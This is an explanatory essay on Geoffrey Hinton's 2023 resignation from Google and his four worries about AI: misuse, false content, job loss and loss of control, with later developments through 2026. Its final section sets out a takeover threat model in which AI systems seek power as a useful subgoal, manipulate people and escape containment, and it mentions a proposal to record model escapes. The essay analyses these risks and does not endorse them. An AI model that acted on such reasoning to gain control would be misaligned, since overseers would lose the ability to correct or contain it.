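# Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023: his separate worries about AI and how the press reported them

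## Hinton, Google and the first days of May 2023

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research on neural networks laid much of the groundwork for today's artificial intelligence (AI). On Monday 1 May 2023, Cade Metz reported in the New York Times that Hinton, then 75, had left Google after a decade there so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Over the following days, Hinton gave interviews to newspapers, magazines and broadcasters in Britain and North America. He talked about people using AI to do harm, a flood of fake pictures and text, lost jobs, and machines that might one day take control from people.

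### A career in neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical system of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength. It learns from data by adjusting those strengths until it gives good answers. Hinton took up the idea as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972, when few researchers believed in it. In a 2024 interview for the University of Edinburgh, he recalled that his supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, kept telling him it was the wrong approach, and that each time Hinton asked for another six months. In 1986 he published a much-cited paper with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams on backpropagation, a procedure that works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Hinton left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada in the 1980s because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money, Metz reported, and he has long opposed the use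 of AI on the battlefield.

Other researchers came round to Hinton's approach in 2012, when he and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, built a network that learned to recognise common objects in photographs and dominated that year's ImageNet contest for image-recognition systems. The three then set up a company to auction their expertise. According to TIME, Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind all bid, and after a week Hinton chose Google, which paid $44 million. He worked there half time from 2013. Sutskever went on to become chief scientist at OpenAI, where he helped build the products that later alarmed Hinton. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, often described as the Nobel Prize of computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

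Reporters in May 2023 routinely introduced Hinton as "the godfather of AI", a nickname older than his resignation. A University of Toronto article, *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*, written while he still worked for Google, called him the "godfather" of deep learning, the branch of AI that uses neural networks with many layers. He had also told the Daily Telegraph that being called the godfather left him "slightly embarrassed", in a profile that the University of Toronto summarised when the Vector Institute for AI research was new. The BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* describes Bengio as another so-called godfather. Hinton's nickname still helps to explain the scale of the coverage. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told Toronto Life for *Rage Against the Machine* (2023) that people took notice because they rarely see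 anyone change sides in this debate, let alone the most influential person in the field.

### What changed in early 2023

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, which is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and Google released its own, Bard, in March 2023. OpenAI announced GPT-4, a more powerful model, the same month. People used GPT-4 in early tests and a company demonstration to draft lawsuits, pass standardised exams and build a working website from a hand-drawn sketch, as CNN's Jennifer Korn reported in *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'*.

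Hinton had assumed for nearly fifty years that the brain was better than anything he and his colleagues could build. During February 2023 he had what he described to TIME as a "slow eureka moment", and came to think that digital systems might already learn better than brains. He had been impressed that PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny, and that identical copies of one model can pool what each of them learns, which brains cannot do.

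This changed what he was afraid of. In The Spectator Australia's *'We may be history'* (2023), the interviewer noted that Hinton had previously worried only about how people would use AI, such as for autonomous weapons or fake news from the likes of Vladimir Putin. He had "always kind of ignored" the threat to humanity's survival. His worry about machines taking over was therefore new in May 2023, but his worry about misuse was not, so an article that presented both as a sudden conversion would have been wrong.

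Others had gone public before Hinton. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually known as the pause letter, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter is dated 22 March, although Bengio signed it on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed at the start, and the count had passed 27,000 by the time of Hinton's interviews. The letter asked four questions: whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, whether to automate away all the jobs, whether to develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation.

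That list is close to Hinton's own, yet he did not sign. Metz reported that Hinton did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public while he worked there. Once he was free to explain himself, he gave CNN a different reason, saying that if people in America stopped, people in China would not. A week later, in Amanpour and Company's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the "Existential Threat" of AI* (2023), he called the demand "completely unrealistic", though perhaps a sensible way of getting media attention.

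### From the March interview to the extinction statement

The resignation was the middle of a longer sequence, and several of the dates are easy to get wrong.

- **1 March 2023.** Brook Silva-Braga of CBS interviewed Hinton at the Vector Institute in Toronto, a date that the Lifeboat Foundation (2023) recorded. GPT-4 was not yet out.
- **25 March.** CBS broadcast the interview. In CBS News' *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In On The Past And Potential Of AI* (2023), Hinton put general-purpose AI "20 years or less" away, where he had until recently thought 20 to 50. Asked about the odds of AI trying to wipe out humanity, he answered that it was "not inconceivable" and would go no further.
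- **March or April.** Hinton gave Google notice. Metz wrote "last month" in an article published on 1 May, which points to April. Andrew Paul, in Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, wrote March. Metz did his interview in the last week of April, and "last month" in a draft from that week would have meant March, so the phrase cannot settle the matter.
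- **24 to 30 April.** Metz interviewed Hinton at home in Toronto. The photograph with a newspaper reprint, Metz's *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (2023), dates from Monday 24 April. On Thursday 27 April Hinton spoke by phone with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, and he declined to discuss the details publicly. He left "at the end of April", as he later told the Edinburgh interviewers.
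- **Monday 1 May.** The Times published the story online. Korn and Paul both wrote that Hinton had spoken to the Times that day, which confuses the interview with its publication. He did speak to the BBC on the Monday, and to The Spectator at a house in north London, ten minutes after the news broke. He also objected on Twitter to one implication of Metz's article, that he had left in order to criticise Google.
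- **Tuesday 2 May.** The story was on the front page of the printed Times. MIT Technology Review published an interview of its own, as Fortune (2023) noted, and Hinton told Jake Tapper on CNN that he wanted to "blow the whistle".
- **Wednesday 3 May.** Hinton spoke at EmTech Digital, a conference that MIT Technology Review runs. Sara Brown reported the talk in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.
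- **Friday 5 May.** Geoff Bennett interviewed him for PBS News Hour's *'Godfather of AI' on dangers technology poses to society* (2023). The day before, Vice President Kamala Harris had met the heads of the leading AI companies to discuss the risks.
- **Tuesday 9 May.** Amanpour and Company, a public-television interview programme, carried his conversation with Hari Sreenivasan.
- **Tuesday 30 May.** Hinton was among the first signatories of the extinction statement.

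The extinction statement, released in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), is a single sentence. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. Bengio signed too, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Sara Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on the day of the statement's release, counted more than 350 other signatories.

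Hinton did not sign the pause letter, which covered propaganda, jobs and control, but within ten weeks he signed a sentence about extinction alone. These choices are weak evidence of how he ranked the dangers, because he objected to the letter's proposed pause, not its list of risks. The sentence he signed also does not specify how extinction would happen. People might cause it deliberately using AI, or AI systems might escape human control.

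### Four worries and the terms for them

Hinton's worries in May 2023 fall under four headings.

1. *Misuse* is harm that people intend and AI helps them carry out. Hinton's phrase for the people, groups or states responsible was "bad actors".
2. *False content* is made-up text, images, audio or video that passes for real, and Hinton feared so much of it that the average person would no longer know what was true.
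3. *Job loss* is the replacement of workers such as paralegals, personal assistants and translators, with the added danger that the gains go to the rich.
4. *Loss of control* is the prospect that AI systems more capable than people will come to decide outcomes against people's wishes, which Hinton also called "taking over".

Dividing his worries into four simplifies them. On PBS Hinton also mentioned political polarisation, bias and discrimination, and he told Metz that he feared the arrival of truly autonomous weapons. The headings also overlap, since false content spread to deceive people is disinformation, which is a kind of misuse.

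The clearest distinction among Hinton's worries is between misuse and loss of control, and it depends on who is making the decisions. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, from after his award, he described the short-term risks as cases where "people are still in charge, but they're misusing it". He included job loss, which stretches the word "misuse", since a firm that replaces a translator with software is saving money and may not intend any harm. In a loss of control, people are no longer in charge, and this can happen without anyone intending harm. Hinton was referring to loss of control when he spoke in May 2023 of an *existential threat*, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or to its control of its own future.

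The underlying problem is *alignment*, or how to make AI systems, including ones smarter than people, act in ways that benefit people. Even a well-intentioned company would have to solve it. Hinton told the EmTech audience that bad actors make this harder, because it has to be done in a world where some people want to build robot soldiers.

Hinton did not always separate these worries when he spoke to reporters, so two careful reporters working from different interviews could have given quite different accounts of them. When the BBC asked him on 1 May what he had meant by bad actors, he began with misuse and ended with loss of control. He imagined Putin giving robots the ability to create their own subgoals, meaning goals adopted as steps towards other goals, and warned that one of these might be to get more power. Four days later, on PBS, he went through fake news, polarisation and unemployment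 one at a time, remarked that many other people talked about those, and said that he wanted to talk about "a different risk", AI taking control from people.

The difference matters in practice because Hinton responded to each worry differently. He wanted governments to treat fake videos like counterfeit money, with serious penalties. He blamed the harm from job loss on how society shares out its gains, which is a political matter. He had no solution for loss of control and asked for research, with about as much money spent on keeping AI systems under control as on making them more powerful. A reader who took these worries as a single warning could not have told which remedy went with which danger, and a reader who found the takeover argument far-fetched might have dismissed the point about fake videos too. Did the coverage of May 2023 keep Hinton's worries separate, and where it combined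 them, did that change what readers could learn from him?

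## Harms caused by people and markets: misuse, false content and job loss

Three of Hinton's four worries are about harm from what people choose to do with AI while they remain in control of it. These harms don't require AI that is more capable than people, so events since 2023 can partly test his judgment. He also suggested a remedy for each.

### Misuse

When Hinton spoke about misuse in May 2023, he mostly had war and elections in mind. Nguyen, in *'Godfather of AI' warns that 'bad actors like Putin or DeSantis'*, quoted him telling MIT Technology Review that bad actors want AI tools "for winning wars or manipulating electorates". His examples were politicians in office. In the PBS interview that Bennett and Cuevas published, he said that many of the organisations developing AI are defence departments, which would not necessarily make being nice to people the first rule of a system. Some,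 he said, would like to build in a rule to kill people of a particular kind.

In Hinton's account of misuse in war, a leader such as Putin wants robots that kill Ukrainians and has no scruples about building them. Robots that wait for orders at every step would fight poorly, so the leader will want them to work out for themselves how to do the job. "You don't want to micromanage them," Hinton said. This freedom, he said, includes the power to set subgoals, so misuse begins to overlap with loss of control. Even without loss of control, the prospect is alarming, because an army of obedient machines would let a government fight without persuading anyone to enlist.

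Hinton worried about misuse largely because he was pessimistic about politics. At EmTech Digital, the interviewer, Will Douglas Heaven, asked whether people would be safe in a world with no bad actors. According to *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, Coconote's machine transcript of the talk, Hinton did not know and said only that it would be safer than a world whose political system cannot even decide to keep assault rifles from teenage boys.

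The Associated Press (AP), in a story that WHYY ran as *4 dangers that most worry AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton*, reported that Hinton suggested a global agreement like the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 might be a good first step towards rules against weaponised AI. The AP added that the convention did not prevent what investigators found were likely Syrian attacks on civilians with chlorine and sarin in 2017 and 2018.

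Syria is a weak objection, because a treaty that restrains most governments is worth having even if some break it. Investigators also established afterwards that the Syrian attacks had probably happened, and the risk of being found out gives governments at least some reason not to cheat. A more serious objection is that violations of an AI treaty might go undetected. Hinton told Metz that, unlike with nuclear weapons, nobody can know whether a company or a country is working on the technology in secret. Governments could avoid that problem by banning the use of autonomous weapons but not their development. Even then, violations could be hard to prove, because a drone that picked its own target may leave much the same wreckage as one with a human pilot, whereas sarin leaves chemical traces.

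Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a report that surfaced on 10 June 2026 about a Ukrainian test near the town of Chasiv Yar, which reportedly took place around mid-2024. According to the report, operators switched drones to a "Terminator mode", and the drones then killed Russian soldiers with no human oversight. If the report is right, these were the first publicly known killings of their kind, and they stayed out of public view for about two years.

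The drones were also Ukrainian, which reverses Hinton's 2023 example. In June 2026 he told NBC News that he used to favour trying very hard to prevent lethal autonomous weapons, but that the war had made the question "much more complicated". Business Insider's *‘Godfather of AI’ Says War in Ukraine Changed His View* (2026) quoted his reason: "Ukraine is surviving because of drones." He found it hard to argue that one country should refuse to use them.

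That concession may go further than the facts require. Business Insider noted that people still pilot and direct most of Ukraine's drones, so the country's survival supports using drones more than it supports making them autonomous. But Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian forces jam them. British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that a human always choose the target, and other NATO countries were having similar debates. One British official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." A treaty is supposed to address that fear by binding the adversary too, but it can do so only if each side believes it would catch the other cheating. Hinton had already explained in 2023 why each side might doubt this.

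Hinton still supports international rules. Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, reported that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter with about 400 scientists in October 2026. The signatories want a global body to decide how securely developers must contain models with hacking skills and to keep a record of escapes. The proposal mainly addresses models escaping, and it would not stop a government from deliberately using one.

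Hinton's list of bad actors has grown to include individuals and small groups. In a September 2025 interview with the Financial Times, he warned that AI could help someone build a bioweapon, as Ma (2026) recounted in *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*. A small group could ignore a treaty, since treaties bind governments. AI is also often misused in more ordinary ways. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* described a romance scam run from Cambodia, in which the operators used a fake dating agency to target young men in Indonesia. They typed some of the prompts themselves and left automated chatbots to keep other conversations going. Police and the companies that run the chatbots should deal with fraud like this, and the Chemical Weapons Convention is not a useful model for doing so.

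### False content

Hinton's other worry about misuse was that people would use false content to influence elections. He usually called this "fake news", a term that doesn't distinguish between three problems with different causes.

The first problem is deliberate disinformation, in which someone spreads a lie for a purpose. The second is a general flood of fakes, which can happen without anyone planning it. Millions of people make convincing pictures and recordings for money, for politics or as a joke, and eventually viewers cannot tell which ones are real. People may then doubt true recordings too, because anyone caught on camera can say the video is a fake. The third is polarisation, which Hinton listed separately on PBS as the risk of "getting people to click on things that make them indignant". Removing every fake from the internet would not solve this problem, because the harm comes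 from a system that selects stories for the anger they provoke, and those stories may be true.

Hinton told Metz that his immediate concern was the flood of false content, but when Hari Sreenivasan pressed him about it on Amanpour and Company, his examples were of disinformation. He said it was fairly clear that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had influenced the Brexit vote by pumping out fake news, and very clear that people had manipulated Facebook to affect the 2016 American election. He gave no evidence for either effect. Both votes took place six years before ChatGPT appeared, so at most they show that propagandists could influence votes without it. The new systems make fakes cheaper and more lifelike, but these examples don't show how much difference that makes.

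Hinton told Sreenivasan that he wanted rules against fake videos, voices and images similar to those against counterfeit money. Governments treat printing money as a serious offence, he said, and also punish anyone who receives a fake note and knowingly passes it on. Under his proposal, someone who used AI to produce a video and did not say so would go to jail for ten years. He considered the threat as serious as counterfeit money, and said he had suggested the idea to Senator Bernie Sanders the week before and that Sanders had liked it.

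The proposal is clever because it would punish people for not labelling AI-made content, not for lying. A court would have to decide only whether AI had made a video and whether its maker had said so, not whether the video was true. A satirist who labelled a spoof would be safe. Because the rule targets the flood of unlabelled AI content, it would not cover a false article that a person wrote unaided or a genuine clip with a misleading caption. Nor would it address polarisation driven by clicks.

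Even there the comparison with money is imperfect. A central bank can identify counterfeits with authority because it issues every genuine banknote, but no equivalent body issues genuine videos. Police would need some way to show that AI had produced an unlabelled clip, which becomes harder as fakes become more lifelike. The second offence, knowingly passing on a fake, would be even harder to prove, since most people who share a fake video presumably believe it.

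Sreenivasan also questioned whether governments and banks had enough incentive to agree on rules for fakes, as they do on standards for currency, where they have money at stake. Hinton did not really dispute this. He said it would be great if governments insisted on marking fake videos, because the videos were so good at manipulating voters, but "some politicians would like to lose democracy." Counterfeiting costs a government money, which gives it a reason to prosecute forgers, but the people in government may benefit from a fake video that helps them win the next election. Hinton settled for a more modest aim, saying, "We can try and at least contain it a bit." That is a fair defence, since laws against counterfeiting have not ended it either, and most shopkeepers still accept cash. But the defence is strongest in countries with independent prosecutors, where democracy is already in less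 danger.

Those prosecutors cannot reach foreign propagandists in any case, and two recent campaigns suggest that a labelling rule would do little to deter them. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, an account of one Russian and one Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, described the Russian one. Its operators ran a sham research organisation called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They hired local people who apparently did not know who they were working for. The main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, though some of the activity seemed designed to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

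The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and, according to Huo (2026) in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, to write updates for their bosses. Much of what the centre published, however, seems to have been original research by its unwitting employees. The Iranian operation relied on invented people. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) counted seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles. Some of the Russian claims spread far enough to draw official denials, according to Antoniuk, while the Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media appeared to attract little attention.

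The main deception in both campaigns was about who was speaking. A "made with AI" label would not have told readers that the journalist did not exist or that Russians controlled the research centre. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, published in February 2026, had already reported that such groups typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. Digital Watch's summary of the same work added that a campaign's impact depended more on the reach and coordination of its accounts than on AI-made content alone. Organised propagandists therefore seem to have more trouble finding an audience than producing text.

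This is only partly reassuring. OpenAI can describe the operators who were caught using its own products, but a more careful group running a different model would not appear in its reports. These cases also do not measure how much false content is circulating. Counting propaganda campaigns, however many of them fail, cannot show whether people can still tell what is true. That would take evidence about what ordinary viewers believe, including whether they have begun to doubt things that really happened.

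### Job loss

AI can lead to job loss even when nobody misuses it or spreads false content, because an employer who uses it well for ordinary work may need fewer people.

An audience member at EmTech asked Hinton about the economic effects over the next one to five years. He said he did not consider himself an expert on that, but described someone he knew who answered letters of complaint to a health service. Each reply used to take 25 minutes but now took five, because the person gave the letter to ChatGPT and checked the answer it wrote. Hinton expected "lots of stuff like that", with some delay because people are slow to adopt new technology, and eventually huge increases in productivity.

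The effect on employment depends on how many letters there are. If each clerk spends a 40-hour week, or 2,400 minutes, only answering complaints, the number of clerks an office needs is the weekly number of letters multiplied by the minutes per letter, divided by 2,400.

| Letters a week | Clerks needed at 25 minutes a letter | Clerks needed at 5 minutes a letter |
|---|---|---|
| 480 | 5 | 1 |
| 960 | 10 | 2 |
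| 2,400 | 25 | 5 |

An office with 480 letters a week therefore goes from five clerks to one if the number of letters stays the same. If the number doubles, the office needs two clerks, and three of the five jobs are still lost. It needs all five clerks again only if the number rises fivefold, to 2,400. In general, when a task takes a fifth of the time it used to and demand grows by a factor of *d*, employment becomes *d*/5 of what it was.

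Demand for a paid service depends partly on its price, and economists call the strength of this response the elasticity of demand. Suppose the saving in labour goes entirely into a lower price, so that the service costs a fifth of what it did. With a constant elasticity *e*, demand is multiplied by 5<sup>*e*</sup> and employment by 5<sup>*e* − 1</sup>. Employment grows if the elasticity is above 1 and stays the same if it is exactly 1. It falls to about 45% of its original level at an elasticity of 0.5, and to 20% at an elasticity of 0.

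Hinton accepts this reasoning when he thinks demand is elastic enough. In June 2025 he named healthcare as an industry that would be safe. He said that if doctors became five times as efficient, everyone could have five times as much care for the same price, and Ma quoted him as saying "there's almost no limit to how much health care people can absorb". By his reasoning, the same fivefold gain would eliminate four in five jobs in the complaints office but none among doctors, because demand for care would grow to match. Both predictions depend on his guesses about demand.

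His guess that the number of complaint letters would stay steady already looks doubtful, because patients have chatbots too, even if quicker replies don't themselves lead people to complain more often. Pulse Today reported remarks by a Dr Townley about the letters seen by Medical Protection, an organisation that supports doctors facing complaints and claims. Letters threatening legal action can now run to 25 pages and cite legal arguments that may not exist, and a very simple complaint can take up five or six pages. Townley called the resulting workload "phenomenal". Healthcare Conferences UK (2026) put "responding to AI-enabled complaints" on the programme of a July 2026 summit on NHS complaints.

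If the number of letters doubles from 480 to 960, and each takes ten minutes to deal with because it is longer, the office needs four clerks instead of one, so most of the jobs survive. Patients may be no better off, though, and the clerks would spend their days checking machine-written replies to machine-written letters. Still, the example is a reason not to estimate job losses by multiplying one person's time saving across a whole economy.

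Economists object more broadly that earlier technologies created jobs as well as destroying them. Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*, reported this objection alongside Hinton's doubt that the pattern will hold this time. Fortune reported that Hinton expects AI to create some new jobs, but far fewer than it removes. The disagreement depends on what AI will eventually be able to do. A clerk displaced by a machine that only writes letters can move to work the machine cannot do. If AI systems become better than people at thinking in general, as Hinton expects, they could do many of the new jobs as well. His forecast of mass unemployment therefore depends on the same prediction about capability as his fear of a takeover, although the harms are different. The more limited forecast, that some kinds of office work will need fewer people,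 does not depend on that prediction.

Hinton thought the efficiency itself could make everyone better off. "In a decent society, that would be great," he told Sreenivasan. He feared that the gains would instead make the rich richer and the poor poorer, which he blamed on how people organise society. At EmTech he added that a wider gap makes a society more violent, and he cited an index, evidently the Gini index of income inequality, that he said predicts violence quite well. Even if unequal countries do tend to be more violent, this does not show how much violence a given rise in inequality would cause. But his point about distribution does not depend on the link to violence. Even a firm that kept every clerk could pass the whole gain to its owners.

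In 2023 Hinton suggested a basic income, a regular payment that everybody receives, but said only that it might "ameliorate" the problem. He has since objected that people get more from work than money. In the Financial Times interview he dismissed the idea of a universal basic income, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put forward, because it "won't deal with human dignity". The two positions are largely consistent, since a payment can relieve poverty without replacing what people valued in their jobs, but they leave him without a remedy for the loss of the work itself.

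He has also become blunter about who will gain. In the same interview he predicted that rich people would use AI to replace workers, with "massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits", adding that "that is the capitalist system." A few weeks later he told Bloomberg that technology companies could not profit from their enormous investments in AI without replacing human labour. If he is right, these companies have a strong reason not to share the gains, although they are the best placed to do so.

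Ma (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get* that Hinton had forecast in December 2025 that AI would become able to "replace many other jobs" during 2026. Ma wrote in January 2026 that layoffs had not spiked, though there was growing evidence that AI was reducing entry-level opportunities for recent graduates. A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had found that companies using AI were much more likely to retrain their staff than to fire them, although layoffs were likely to rise.

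These findings are more compatible than they seem. A complaints office can shrink from five clerks to one without firing anybody if it retrains its staff and does not replace those who leave. The people harmed are then applicants who never get an interview, who are not included in layoff counts. Layoff counts also cannot test Hinton's main claim, which is about where the money goes. Testing it would require comparing changes in wages with changes in profits at firms that adopt AI.

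## AI systems gaining control: Hinton's argument step by step

In three interviews within a week, at EmTech Digital, on PBS and on Amanpour and Company, Hinton argued that AI systems might take control even if everyone involved meant well. If that happened, people could no longer press their government to change the rules, as they still can when they lose their jobs to AI or vote for a candidate because of a fake video. His argument, pieced together from the three interviews, has five premises.

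1. Digital systems may learn better than brains do.
2. They will therefore become smarter than people.
3. A system that has a goal and can set its own subgoals will find that more control helps with almost any goal.
4. It could gain control by manipulating people, even with no direct access to machinery.
5. Less intelligent beings are unlikely to contain more intelligent ones.

Hinton supported his claim about learning with rough figures. He extrapolated from those figures, and from what GPT-4 could do, to his claim about intelligence. He based his claim about control on reasoning about means and ends. For manipulation and containment, he relied almost entirely on analogies, mostly with small children.

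### How brains and digital systems learn

A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and Hinton estimated that the large language models of 2023 had about a trillion. Yet he guessed at EmTech that GPT-4 contained roughly a thousand times as much general knowledge as any one person has. If these figures are right, each connection in the model stores about 100,000 times as much knowledge as a connection in the brain. Hinton suspected that backpropagation was a better way of learning than whatever the brain uses.

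Hinton explained backpropagation to the audience with a network that decides whether a picture shows a bird, according to Coconote's transcript. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, comes to 30,000 numbers. One layer of units might respond to edges. The next might respond to two edges that meet in a point, which could be a beak, or to a ring of edges, which could be an eye. A third might respond to a beak and an eye in the right positions. Nobody could set all those connections by hand, so the network starts with random ones and gives a useless answer, such as 0.5, when shown a bird. Backpropagation works backwards from the error and calculates which small change to each connection would nudge the answer to 0.501. After enough pictures and small changes, the network can recognise birds.

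Hinton also argued that AI models can share what they learn much faster than people can. Engineers can run 10,000 copies of one model on different machines and give each copy different data. The copies then average the changes to their connections, so each one gains what all of them learned. On Amanpour and Company, Hinton said that models share trillions of bits a second this way, while people share a few hundred through sentences.

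People cannot share knowledge by copying connection strengths from one brain to another, because no two brains are wired alike. Hinton gave the engineering background in a Cambridge lecture on 25 May, whose abstract appears in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). Digital computers can run exactly the same computation on different pieces of hardware, but they need a lot of energy and very precise manufacture. A low-power analog machine could exploit the quirks of its own hardware, but what it learned would be tied to that hardware. The same is true of the brain, which runs on about 30 watts. Hinton told PBS that a digital model uses something like a megawatt in training.

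The argument from copying is stronger, because it describes what engineers already do. The comparison of connections is weaker, because people use many of their connections to see, walk and keep their balance rather than to store general knowledge. GPT-4 had also been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it might know more even if its way of learning was worse.

Critics had long made a related point, that people can learn from far fewer examples than a neural network needs. Hinton answered it in a panel discussion that CBMM, a research centre at MIT, posted online. He said the critics had been comparing an MIT undergraduate with an untrained network, and that the difference in efficiency is much smaller when the undergraduate and a large language model both learn a new task. This is a fair reply, since the undergraduate also has about twenty years of prior learning.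 But a smaller difference doesn't show that the model learns more efficiently than the student. The digital advantage that Hinton could demonstrate was in how much data copies of a model can process and share.

### From knowing more to reasoning better

A system can store a lot of knowledge without being able to reason, so the second premise needs separate support. Hinton conceded at EmTech that reasoning was the area where people were still ahead, but GPT-4's answer to a puzzle had impressed him. He told it that some rooms in his house were white, some blue and some yellow, that yellow paint fades to white within a year, and that he wanted every room to be white in two years' time. GPT-4 advised him to paint the blue rooms yellow.

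He rated this as the reasoning of someone with an IQ of 80 or 90 and repeated a friend's comparison to imagined genetic engineers who have raised grizzly bears' IQ to 65, taught them English, and now propose to raise their IQ to 210. The comparison shows why someone might be nervous about the next step, but it isn't evidence that the step is possible.

Three people in the audience doubted that they could. One asked whether the models would stop improving once they had used up the available data. Hinton called this a ray of hope, but thought there was plenty of data left in images and video, which also teach a system how objects behave in space. Another asked whether language models lacked semantics, meaning any grasp of what words refer to. Hinton found it hard to believe that a system could solve the paint puzzle without understanding it, and he pointed to Google robots that close a drawer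 when someone asks them to. He gave Sreenivasan a similar answer to the charge that chatbots are only autocomplete, saying that a system has to understand what the speaker is saying to predict the next word really well.

A man at the consultancy PwC asked how AI could be an existential threat if it learns only what people teach it, whereas human knowledge has advanced through thought experiments such as Einstein's. Hinton answered by comparing chatbots to AlphaZero, a chess program. One part of it evaluates positions, another suggests sensible moves and a third calculates ahead. Without the third part, and with only human experts to learn from, it would still play a pretty good game. Hinton thought the chatbots of 2023 were at that stage. He expected them to get much smarter once they could reason internally and check their beliefs for consistency, and they could then do thought experiments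 of their own.

This prediction has held up well. In late May 2026 Hinton spoke at a conference in New York on a day when an AI system had solved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply to it. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Hinton was delighted. He explained that when a model reasons from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, it can learn from the inconsistency without any new data. Hinton thought language models could get "hugely smarter" this way.

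An inconsistency shows that at least one belief is wrong, but not which one. A proof can settle the matter in mathematics, but in medicine or politics somebody usually has to gather evidence, which is slower. AI systems have advanced even in those fields. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude model had helped to discover an enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). Results like these are an answer to the man from PwC, who asked how AI could get beyond what people had taught it. They do not establish that AI is better than people at everything, but a takeover would require superiority in only a few skills, such as planning, breaking into computers and persuading people.

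### Why a machine would want anything

At EmTech, Heaven said the argument seemed to be missing a step, because smart machines would still need some motivation of their own. Hinton agreed. He said people have built-in goals from evolution, such as eating, avoiding injury and reproducing, and groups that suppress them don't last. His example was the Shakers, a religious community that didn't believe in sex. Digital systems did not evolve, he said, so they have no built-in goals, and all might be well if people could choose goals for them.

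Hinton's worry was about subgoals, the intermediate steps toward a goal. He told Bennett and Cuevas on PBS that someone who wants to get to the airport adopts the subgoal of finding a taxi. He argued that an AI system able to set subgoals would soon identify getting more power as one that helps with everything else people ask of it. Brown quoted him as saying at EmTech that "getting more control is a very good subgoal". On this argument, a system that has a task and can plan could seek power without desiring it for its own sake.

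Bennett asked whether an AI system would need some form of sentience to want control. Hinton declined to discuss sentience because he thought it would confuse the issue, and he was right that his argument doesn't depend on it. A route planner can work out that a traveller needs a taxi to the airport without being sentient. Hinton has since made his case harder to defend by describing AI systems as "beings". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in 2026, according to Lichtenberg, that researchers are creating "interactive fiction" and that a model can produce human-sounding words without experiencing anything. An unfeeling system that plans well enough could still take control, so Lichtenberg was wrong to write that much of the urgency would deflate if Hinton were wrong about AI sentience.

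Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, objects more directly. In remarks that ThePrint reported, he argued that people want to dominate one another because they are social animals, and that this desire has nothing to do with intelligence. "Machines will only desire domination if we hardwire it into them," he said. Hinton can accept this, since he argues that a machine would seek control only as a means to other goals. But one of his examples is open to LeCun's objection. He told The Spectator Australia that a baby who keeps dropping a spoon for his mother to pick up is trying to get control of her, because control makes other goals easier. A baby is a social animal with evolved drives, so his behavior is poor evidence about a machine that has none.

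Philosophers call the idea behind Hinton's third premise *instrumental convergence*, and Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had argued for it well before 2023. To see why it is plausible, suppose a machine must choose between two doors, and nobody knows its goal. One door leads to a single outcome, and the other lets it choose among nine. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most, there is a 9 in 10 chance that the second door offers that outcome. Having more options is a form of power, and it helps achieve most of the goals the machine could have.

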